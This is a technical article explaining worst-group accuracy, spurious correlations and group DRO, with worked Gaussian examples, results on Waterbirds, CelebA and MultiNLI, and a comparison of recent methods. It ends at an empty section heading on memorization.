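# Worst-group accuracy and data models that separate invariant from environmental features

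## Groups, environments and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier trained on photographs in which most waterbirds are on water can rely on the background to identify the kind of bird. It can be right most of the time and still misclassify a waterbird standing on land as a landbird. The same failure occurs in medical diagnosis, where errors are more serious. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite networks for recognizing pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

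This is hard to detect from average accuracy, so researchers compute accuracy separately for each kind of example and report the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. The two numbers can differ widely, and still do in current work. In *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a remedy, a network with ordinary training reaches 95.5% average accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, but 44.6% on its worst group. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs like the one above.

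### Labels, attributes and groups

Terminology varies between papers. The label y is the class that the classifier should predict, here waterbird or landbird. The attribute a is the value of another property of the example, here a water or land background. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and attribute value, written g = (y, a), so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, where the background follows its usual correlation with the label. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

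A spurious correlation is an association between label and attribute that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Published definitions differ. Ye and colleagues require the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, which cannot be literally true of the training data, where the attribute does predict the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) counts a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Under this definition, whoever builds the classifier must decide which correlations are spurious, and a single training set cannot settle the question.

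### A model of the data

Exact statements about such classifiers require some account of where the inputs come from. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv depend on the label and, for birds, include the shape of the beak and claws. The environmental features z_e, such as a water scene, depend on the background. The function τ turns both into the pixels of an image x. The classifier receives only x, with no indication of which parts come from z_inv and which from z_e.

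Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, distinguish the two kinds of feature more sharply. The joint distribution of the invariant features and the label is the same in every environment, while the distribution of the environmental features can vary. They also assume that τ never maps two different sets of features to the same input, so the features could in principle be recovered from the pixels. Many papers, including *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), call invariant features "core" and environmental features "spurious".

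How the background gets into a prediction follows from Bayes' theorem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe each input by its invariant features and its attribute, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(z_inv | y) / P(z_inv)] × [P(a | y, z_inv) / P(a | z_inv)] × P(y)

The first factor concerns the bird itself and is assumed to be stable between training and use. The last factor is the frequency of the class. The middle factor contains the spurious correlation. If water backgrounds are more common among waterbirds than among birds in general, this factor is greater than 1 for the label "waterbird" in any picture with water, whatever bird the picture shows. If background and label are independent, the factor equals 1 and the background has no effect.

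### Two meanings of "environment"

Ming and colleagues use "environment" to mean an attribute of each example. Their environment e is water or land, and their groups are pairs (y, e). Arjovsky and colleagues use the word to mean a source of data with its own distribution, such as a location, a period or a set of measuring conditions. They give the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Green pasture might appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one environment and 90% of those from a second environment in another country. Each environment contains cows on grass and cows elsewhere.

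Both meanings of "environment" can apply to the same data. Ming and colleagues train on collections of bird images in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds of each kind have their usual background. They count two environments within each collection, whereas Arjovsky's definition makes each collection a single environment.

The meaning chosen for "environment" also affects what the person training the classifier has to know. Somebody must annotate the attribute for each picture, whereas the source often comes with the data. Information about the source is easily lost, however, when data from different sources are shuffled together. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this common practice because it destroys the evidence of which correlations changed between sources. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) notes that the variable e can stand for a sensitive demographic group in research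 on fairness and for an environment in research on generalization. Confusion is least likely if "environment" means only the source and "attribute" means the value that an example carries.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Let f be a classifier and p_g the share of group g in the data. Its accuracy on the group, its average accuracy and its worst-group accuracy are

Acc_g(f) = P(f(x) = y | g)

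Acc_avg(f) = Σ_g p_g · Acc_g(f)

Acc_wg(f) = min_g Acc_g(f)

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) defines worst-group accuracy this way, using the test examples of each group. Sagawa and colleagues instead use the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate of any group and equals one minus the worst-group accuracy.

Papers choose the shares p_g in the average differently. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, weight the groups by their size in the training data. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) takes the shares from the test distribution. If the test set contains a larger share of minority examples than the training set, the two conventions give different averages for the same classifier. This choice does not affect worst-group accuracy, which is a minimum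 over the groups and uses no weights.

### What the lowest figure guarantees

There is a good reason to care about the minimum even for someone who does not expect to meet the worst group very often. Suppose that a new environment contains the same groups in new proportions q_g, and that within each group the examples have the same distribution P_g as before. The new environment is then a mixture, Σ_g q_g P_g, and the accuracy of the classifier there is

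Acc_new(f) = Σ_g q_g · Acc_g(f) ≥ min_g Acc_g(f)

since a weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest term. The two sides are equal when the new environment consists entirely of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the same argument for the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Over all possible mixtures, the expected loss is highest when all the weight is on one group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a floor for every environment of this kind, and nobody has to predict the proportions in order to use it.

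Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call a change in group proportions alone a subpopulation shift. Their benchmark, *WILDS*, covers shifts that occur in practice. One of its tasks is to identify land use from satellite images, where the groups are regions of the world. One model scores 55.3% on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa, so its accuracy on any mixture of the two sets lies between those figures.

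The guarantee no longer holds if the new environment contains a group that was not included in the minimum. Koh and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, domain generalization. In their example, a model learns from tissue slides from some hospitals and must work at another. Yang and colleagues likewise classify an attribute value absent from training as a separate type of shift.

The inequality can also fail, less visibly, when the distribution inside a group changes. It uses Acc_g(f) as measured under P_g. If the group's distribution becomes some other Q_g, the new accuracy may be lower than every term in the old sum. Jo and colleagues built a test of this from CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair and blond men are the smallest group. Among blond men, they kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO, a training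 method that minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, had reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on the original data. On the altered data it reached 59.8%. Some of that drop may come from having fewer blond men to train on, but a drop of almost 30 points is a serious warning against treating worst-group accuracy as a lower bound when groups can change internally.

One can also describe the glasses as a change of proportions among finer groups. If blond men with glasses and blond men without them are separate groups, all the weight moves from one to the other at test time. The minimum accuracy over coarse groups is not a lower bound on accuracy for the finer groups inside them, so the choice of groups determines which changes the guarantee covers.

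### A worked example

A case with two features shows how far the average and the minimum can diverge. Let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the attribute a equal y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%. The input is the pair (x_inv, x_env), with

x_inv ~ N(y, 1) and x_env ~ N(a, 0.25)

where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the two features are independent once y and a are known. Sagawa and colleagues used a version with 100 features of each kind in 2020. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyze the two-feature case on a different scale. They give the environmental feature mean 2 and variance 1, which amounts to doubling x_env.

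A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) predicts the sign of the score s = w₁x_inv + w₂x_env. Within any one group the score is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean w₁y + w₂a and variance w₁² + 0.25w₂². The prediction is correct when s has the same sign as y. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the accuracies are

majority groups (a = y): Φ((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.25w₂²))

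minority groups (a = −y): Φ((w₁ − w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.25w₂²))

With weights (1, 2), the variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Accuracy on the majority groups is Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12), or 98.3%. Accuracy on the minority groups is Φ(−1/√2) = Φ(−0.71), or 24.0%, which is much worse than guessing. The average is 0.95 × 98.3 + 0.05 × 24.0, or 94.6%. With weights (1, 0), the environmental feature disappears from both formulas, and accuracy on every group is Φ(1), or 84.1%. The table also includes a classifier that uses only the environmental feature, and each classifier's average accuracy if all four groups were equally common.

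| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average, 95% majority | Average, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| (1, 2) | 98.3% | 24.0% | 94.6% | 61.1% |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second row illustrates the mixture argument. In a new environment where a equals y in 80% of cases, the classifier with weights (1, 2) has an accuracy of 83.4%. If the correlation reverses and a equals y in only 5% of cases, its accuracy is 27.7%. Changing the group proportions cannot lower its accuracy below 24.0%, but changing the distributions within the groups can. For example, if the environmental feature becomes twice as strong, with mean 2a instead of a, accuracy on the minority groups falls to Φ(−3/√2), or 1.7%. The classifier with weights (1, 0) stays at 84.1% in all these cases, but only because the distribution of x_inv has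 not changed. If the variance of x_inv rose from 1 to 4, say because the photographs were blurred, this classifier's accuracy would drop to 69.1%.

Garg and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can exceed 84.1% accuracy on its worst group. Giving the environmental feature any weight, positive or negative, helps one pair of groups, hurts the other, and adds noise to the score. The same limit holds for nonlinear classifiers, because worst-group accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy on an equal mixture of the four groups. In that mixture, x_env carries no information about y, so average accuracy is at most the 84.1% that x_inv allows.

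Garg and colleagues use this example to argue for models with separate branches. The best single linear classifier has an error of 15.9%, whereas two specialists, one for the majority groups and one for the minority groups, would achieve 1.3%, a gap of 14.6 points. But the specialists' error is low because each is applied to the right groups. A model that has to infer the group from x is still subject to the limit of 84.1%, however many branches it has.

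### Why ordinary training selects the first classifier

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n training examples and a loss ℓ that penalizes wrong predictions, it chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss:

minimize (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Groups do not appear in this formula, but their sizes affect the result because the average loss is the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data. In the example, moving from weights (1, 0) to weights (1, 2) raises accuracy by 14.2 points on 95% of the data, which adds 13.5 points to the average. It lowers accuracy by 60.2 points on the other 5%, which subtracts 3.0 points. The net gain is about 10.5 points, so a procedure that minimizes average error selects weights (1, 2). It would select (1, 0) only if the majority groups made up less than about 81% of the data.

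In practice, training minimizes a smooth loss instead of the error count, but this also favors using the environmental feature. Suppose the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)), and the weights are (w, 0), so the classifier ignores the environmental feature. The slope of the average loss with respect to w₂ is then −E[y·x_env] times a positive number. Since y·x_env has mean 1 in the majority groups and −1 in the minority groups, its overall mean is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The slope is therefore negative for any w, so adding a small positive weight on the background lowers the loss, and ERM on this distribution cannot settle on the classifier that ignores the background.

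If future data have the same distribution as the training data, the first classifier is better by a wide margin. Rosenfeld and colleagues make a related distinction in their model between the Bayes classifier and the optimal invariant predictor. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on a given distribution, uses the environmental features because they are informative there. The optimal invariant predictor is the best classifier that uses all the invariant features and no environmental ones. It has a higher error on that distribution but is unaffected when the environmental features change.

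### The dispute over "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. It arises by chance or because a third variable causes both. Rosenfeld and colleagues complain that machine-learning papers use "spurious" for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. That includes features caused by the label, whose correlation with it is not spurious in the statistical sense. Rosenfeld and colleagues use "environmental" instead.

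In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the task is to predict Y. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in every environment, but the best coefficient for X₂ depends on how noisy the environment is. They therefore call the correlation between X₂ and Y spurious, although X₂ is a direct effect of Y.

A correlation can also be spurious to a statistician but useful for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, but their correlation is stable, so a model could use it to predict the tide. In a first sample of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to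 the task or failed on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it did social harm.

The data model above separates invariant from environmental features by their stability, not by causal direction. One would naturally say that being a waterbird causes a bird to have a certain beak, which makes the invariant feature an effect of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues present their own model in that direction, but remark that the invariant features could equally well cause the label. The distribution of the data would be the same.

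## Waterbirds and training for the worst group

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires data with a known attribute and enough examples of every group. Sagawa and colleagues prepared three such benchmarks in 2019 (Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI) and used them to test group DRO. Researchers still compare new methods with group DRO on these benchmarks.

### The three benchmarks

Waterbirds consists of composite pictures. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which records the species of each bird and exactly which pixels it occupies. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest from a second collection, Places. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds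 on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the resulting group sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%.

Unlike the training set, the test set has half of each kind of bird on each background. It contains 642 waterbirds on land, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). With the training proportions, it would have had about 64, too few to measure accuracy reliably. Balancing the test set also changes the average accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. They balanced the validation set, which is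 used to choose settings such as the length of training, in the same way. In practice, a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data, which they expect would make tuning harder and noisier.

Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA was not constructed to correlate the label with the attribute. The label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the other counts as 22,880 blond women, 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men. The imbalance is less symmetrical than in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men are blond, so a male face is strong evidence against the label "blond", whereas a female face is weak evidence either way because 24% of the women are blond.

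MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The writers often used negation to produce a contradiction, so the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six groups. The smallest, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, consists of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first. About 76% of the training examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one.

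Sagawa and colleagues pooled MultiNLI's published training and development data and split them again, with 30% for testing, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the original development set, where the worst group has 87 examples, so a single example changes that group's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Three of the methods tested had exactly the same average score.

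### From the worst mixture to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is older than this work. It starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the classifier might meet, and chooses the parameters θ whose highest expected loss over that set is lowest:

minimize over θ: max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The hard part is choosing 𝒬. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, training may prepare the model for very unlikely distributions and make it perform worse on likely ones. Group DRO uses prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to choose a smaller set, which consists of all mixtures Σ_g q_g P_g of the groups, where the proportions q_g are nonnegative and sum to 1.

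Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g. The expected loss on a mixture, Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, by the same argument as for accuracy. Hence

max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) = max_g L_g(θ)

and protecting against the worst mixture comes down to minimizing the loss of the worst group. In practice L_g is the average loss over the training examples of the group. The training procedure must know the group of every example, but the classifier receives only x, so it can run on new inputs that nobody has annotated.

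### The algorithm step by step

The simplest approach would be to find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that group alone. An earlier algorithm for group DRO chose the worst group in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and changes the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats four operations:

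1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

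The effect is easier to see in a batch version, which updates all the weights at once. Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, and η_q is 1.

| Group | Loss | Weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.120 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.14 |

The third group now has 57% of the weight in the loss used for the next gradient step. If it were the waterbirds on land, ordinary training would give it 1.2%. A second update with the same losses would raise its weight to 84%. Because each update multiplies the weights, a group's weight depends on the sum of its losses so far. If training brings the third group's loss below the other groups' losses, its weight starts to fall.

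For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over T steps gives an expected worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the best achievable. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Running time differed by less than 5% from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### What happens when the training loss reaches zero

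Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, on MultiNLI. With the usual settings and long training, ERM reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, first with these settings and then with two kinds of stronger regularization, which keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly.

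| Setting | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the first row, group DRO brings no gain on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The reason is that these networks are large enough to fit every training example. The average training loss is Σ_g p_g L_g, where p_g is the group's share of the data, and no loss is negative. It follows that

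L_g ≤ (average loss) / p_g

For waterbirds on land, 1/p_g is about 86, so an average loss of 0.0001 means this group's loss is at most 0.0086. As the average loss goes to zero, so does the maximum group loss. A network that fits every training example is therefore optimal under both objectives, and reweighting the groups barely changes its loss. The ERM networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly. Their test errors came from poor generalization in that group.

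The two methods can still find different networks, because many parameter settings give zero training loss. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly under the usual settings, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher.

An ℓ₂ penalty discourages large weights by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the image networks for a single pass through the data, instead of 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones they misclassified. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, while group DRO classified 97.5%.

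Regularization made ERM worse on both image benchmarks, so it is not a remedy on its own. It reduces the difference between training and test accuracy in each group, which helps the worst group only if the objective has kept that group's training accuracy high. On MultiNLI, ℓ₂ penalties did not help at any strength tried, and the gain came from stopping training after three passes. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that network size also matters.

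### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize less well than large ones. In the group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that is larger for smaller groups:

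minimize over θ: max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant chosen using the validation set. The square root follows the general form of theoretical bounds on the difference between training and test loss. With C = 2, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If both groups have the same training loss, the adjusted loss is 0.23 higher for the waterbirds, and the algorithm shifts weight toward them.

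The added term does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. It affects training only by changing which group is chosen as the worst, and in ERM it would be a constant with no effect.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting the worst-group error rate by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalized, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. A larger C is not always better, since with C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups improved at the expense of landbirds on land.

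### Is upweighting the small groups enough?

A simpler remedy is to fix the weights in advance. Upweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so on Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Drawing training examples equally often from every group has much the same effect.

For convex losses, some fixed weights would suffice. Group DRO can be seen as a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the loss and the other chooses the mixture to raise it. If the loss is convex in θ, and the sets of parameters and mixtures are convex and compact, there is a pair (θ*, Q*) at which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. At that point θ* minimizes the average loss under the fixed mixture Q*, so it solves a weighted ERM problem. However, the weights in Q* depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the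 original problem, and they need not be inversely proportional to group size.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights that make weighted training find the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, where the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0. This can happen, for example, if θ₁ has loss 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, θ₂ has the reverse, and θ* has loss 0.6 on both. Under any weights that add up to 1, θ* has a weighted loss of 0.6. The better of θ₁ and θ₂ has a weighted loss equal to the smaller weight, which is at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects θ*. This could not occur with convex losses, because the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₂ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, which is lower than the loss of θ*.

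In their final experiment, Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times, with some additional tuning of C for group DRO. The 2019 worst-group accuracies were:

| Benchmark | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Upweighting achieves most of the improvement on the two image benchmarks. On MultiNLI it does worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasizes the rarest group and loses accuracy on the others.

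Later results narrow that difference. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a group-balanced sampling method from 2022 at 69.6% on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic comments, the same method scores 72.0% and group DRO scores 70.0%, a gap within the variation between runs. Balanced sampling is therefore a reasonable first attempt, but the MultiNLI result is a good reason not to rely on it.

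### When the groups are wrong or missing

Group DRO protects only the groups someone has defined, but the definition need not be perfect. In a second CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four attributes with no special relevance, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

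Lipstick correlates with gender closely enough to separate most of the relevant cases. A worse division into groups can make the method useless. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) show this with a small example in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. The attribute S and the label Y are each 0 or 1. The two training groups are equal in size, and S is 0 for half of the examples in each.

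- In the first group, Y is always 1 when S is 1, and either label is equally likely when S is 0.
- In the second group, Y is always 0 when S is 0, and either label is equally likely when S is 1.

S equals Y in 75% of cases in both groups, and therefore in every mixture of them, so no choice of group weights can weaken the correlation. Each group contains both examples that support the correlation and examples that contradict it, so Zhou and colleagues also weight individual examples within the groups.

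Group DRO can also do worse than ERM on an omitted group. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the population has at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM already minimizes the worst loss among the remaining groups, or group DRO can select a model with a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM has. The result guarantees only one such group, and the first outcome is harmless, so the result is a reason for caution but not evidence that omission usually does damage.

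The hardest case is a training set without any minority examples. Roder and Schweighofer removed both minority groups from Waterbirds, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Group DRO then scored 27.6% on the worst group and ERM 33.4%. Two other approaches do much better there:

- Roder and Schweighofer paste the birds onto other backgrounds, using a network that learned to locate birds from 287 annotated pictures, and reach about 92%.
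- *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) stays above 90% without minority examples by using the internal representations of models trained on images and text together.

The background can still mislead such models. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests without training on Waterbirds, the image-and-text model CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, scored 70.6%, even with instructions to ignore the background.

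### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Among the comparisons considered here, three methods from 2025 have the best scores, each on a different benchmark. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, keep the worst-group loss and add a penalty on the network's internal representation. Their method, SCER, computes the mean representation of each group. The difference between the means for the same kind of bird on two backgrounds gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the means for two kinds of bird on the same background gives a core direction. Training then discourages the classifier from using the spurious direction and encourages it to use the core direction.

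The other two methods train a network without group labels and then use a smaller labeled set to refit its final layer. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) introduces DPE, which replaces that layer with a set of classifiers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* introduces GSR, which uses the labeled set to weight each training example.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
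|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019) | Training set; validation set for tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| SCER (2025) | Training set | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% |
| DPE (2025) | Validation set, for fitting and tuning | 94.1% | 90.3% | 75.3% |
| GSR (2025) | Validation set, for weighting and tuning | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| MARLA (2026) | Validation set, for tuning only | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% |
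| SAGE (2026) | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | – |

MARLA is the method of Gourabathina and colleagues. It and *SAGE* are among the methods that look for the weak groups themselves.

The best scores exceed those of 2019 by 2.7 points on Waterbirds, 2.5 on CelebA and 0.8 on MultiNLI, which is modest progress for six years. Sagawa and colleagues report statistical uncertainties of 1.1, 2.3 and 1.4 points for their own figures, so only the Waterbirds gain clearly exceeds the uncertainty. The reduction in labels is more impressive, since DPE and GSR need no group labels for the training set.

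On Waterbirds, though, the comparison favors methods that fit on the validation set, because that set is balanced and contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. These methods use fewer labels overall but more labeled examples from the group that determines the score. Part of DPE's lead also comes from how its underlying network is trained. With a more ordinary training procedure, DPE scores 91.0% on Waterbirds.

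Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, close to the original 2019 figures. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training based on average rather than worst-group validation accuracy and obtained 82.2% on Waterbirds. Park and colleagues use a figure of 78.6% from the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. SCER is 12.6 points above that figure but 0.2 points below the 2019 result.

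## A Gaussian model in which larger classifiers fail minority groups

In the 2019 experiments, networks that fitted every training example gained little from group DRO on two of the three benchmarks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues followed up in 2020 by varying the size of the model. Researchers had come to expect a larger model to have lower test error, even when a smaller one already fits all the training data. In the 2020 experiments, larger models did have lower average error, but their error on the worst group was higher.

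### Model size and worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss by group size, as in the upweighting experiments of 2019. On CelebA they trained convolutional networks of increasing width. On Waterbirds they used random features, which are fixed random functions of the input, and trained only a linear classifier on top of them. More random features make a larger model. They repeated this on synthetic data. The worst-group test errors were:

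| Data | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | at least 42.4% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose a model that misclassifies more than half of the blond men.

The synthetic data are the 100-feature version of the two-feature example from the first section, with variance σ_inv² for each invariant ("core") feature and σ_env² for each environmental ("spurious") feature. Two parameters describe the difficulty of a training set. The majority fraction p_maj is the share of examples in which a = y. The spurious-core information ratio is

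r = σ_inv² / σ_env²

A high ratio means that the environmental features indicate the attribute more clearly than the invariant features indicate the label. Bird photographs could plausibly have a high ratio, since water fills much of the picture and looks similar everywhere, while a beak is small and may be turned away from the camera.

Larger models did worse on the worst group when both parameters were high. When Sagawa and colleagues lowered either one far enough, extra size no longer hurt accuracy on that group, so size alone is not the cause.

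### Noise features and memorization

To explain the result, Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a simpler model with one invariant feature, one environmental feature and N noise features. With the variance of the invariant feature set to 1, it is

x_inv ~ N(y, 1), x_env ~ N(a, σ_env²), x_noise ~ N(0, (σ²/N)·I)

where I is the identity matrix, so the noise features are independent of one another. They carry no information about the label or the attribute. Dividing the variance by N keeps the squared length of the whole noise vector close to σ², however many noise features there are.

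When N is much larger than the number of training examples n, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. A linear classifier can then memorize a training example by adding a small multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which changes the example's score and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. Memorization does not help classify a new example, because the new example's noise vector is almost perpendicular to all the memorized ones.

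*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) adds noise features to a similar model. In the training data, the attribute matches the label in 90% of cases, and the environmental feature has a larger scale, which makes it faster to learn. Without noise features, training first puts weight on the environmental feature and fits the majority. It then shifts weight to the invariant feature to reduce the remaining errors, and the final classifier is accurate on new minority examples. With noise features, training removes those errors by memorizing the minority examples, so the weight does not shift to the invariant feature.

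They also looked for memorization in a network trained on Waterbirds. For each training picture, they estimated how much the predicted probability of the correct label would drop if that picture were left out of training. The estimates were higher for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, as the memorization argument predicts.

### The cost of memorizing

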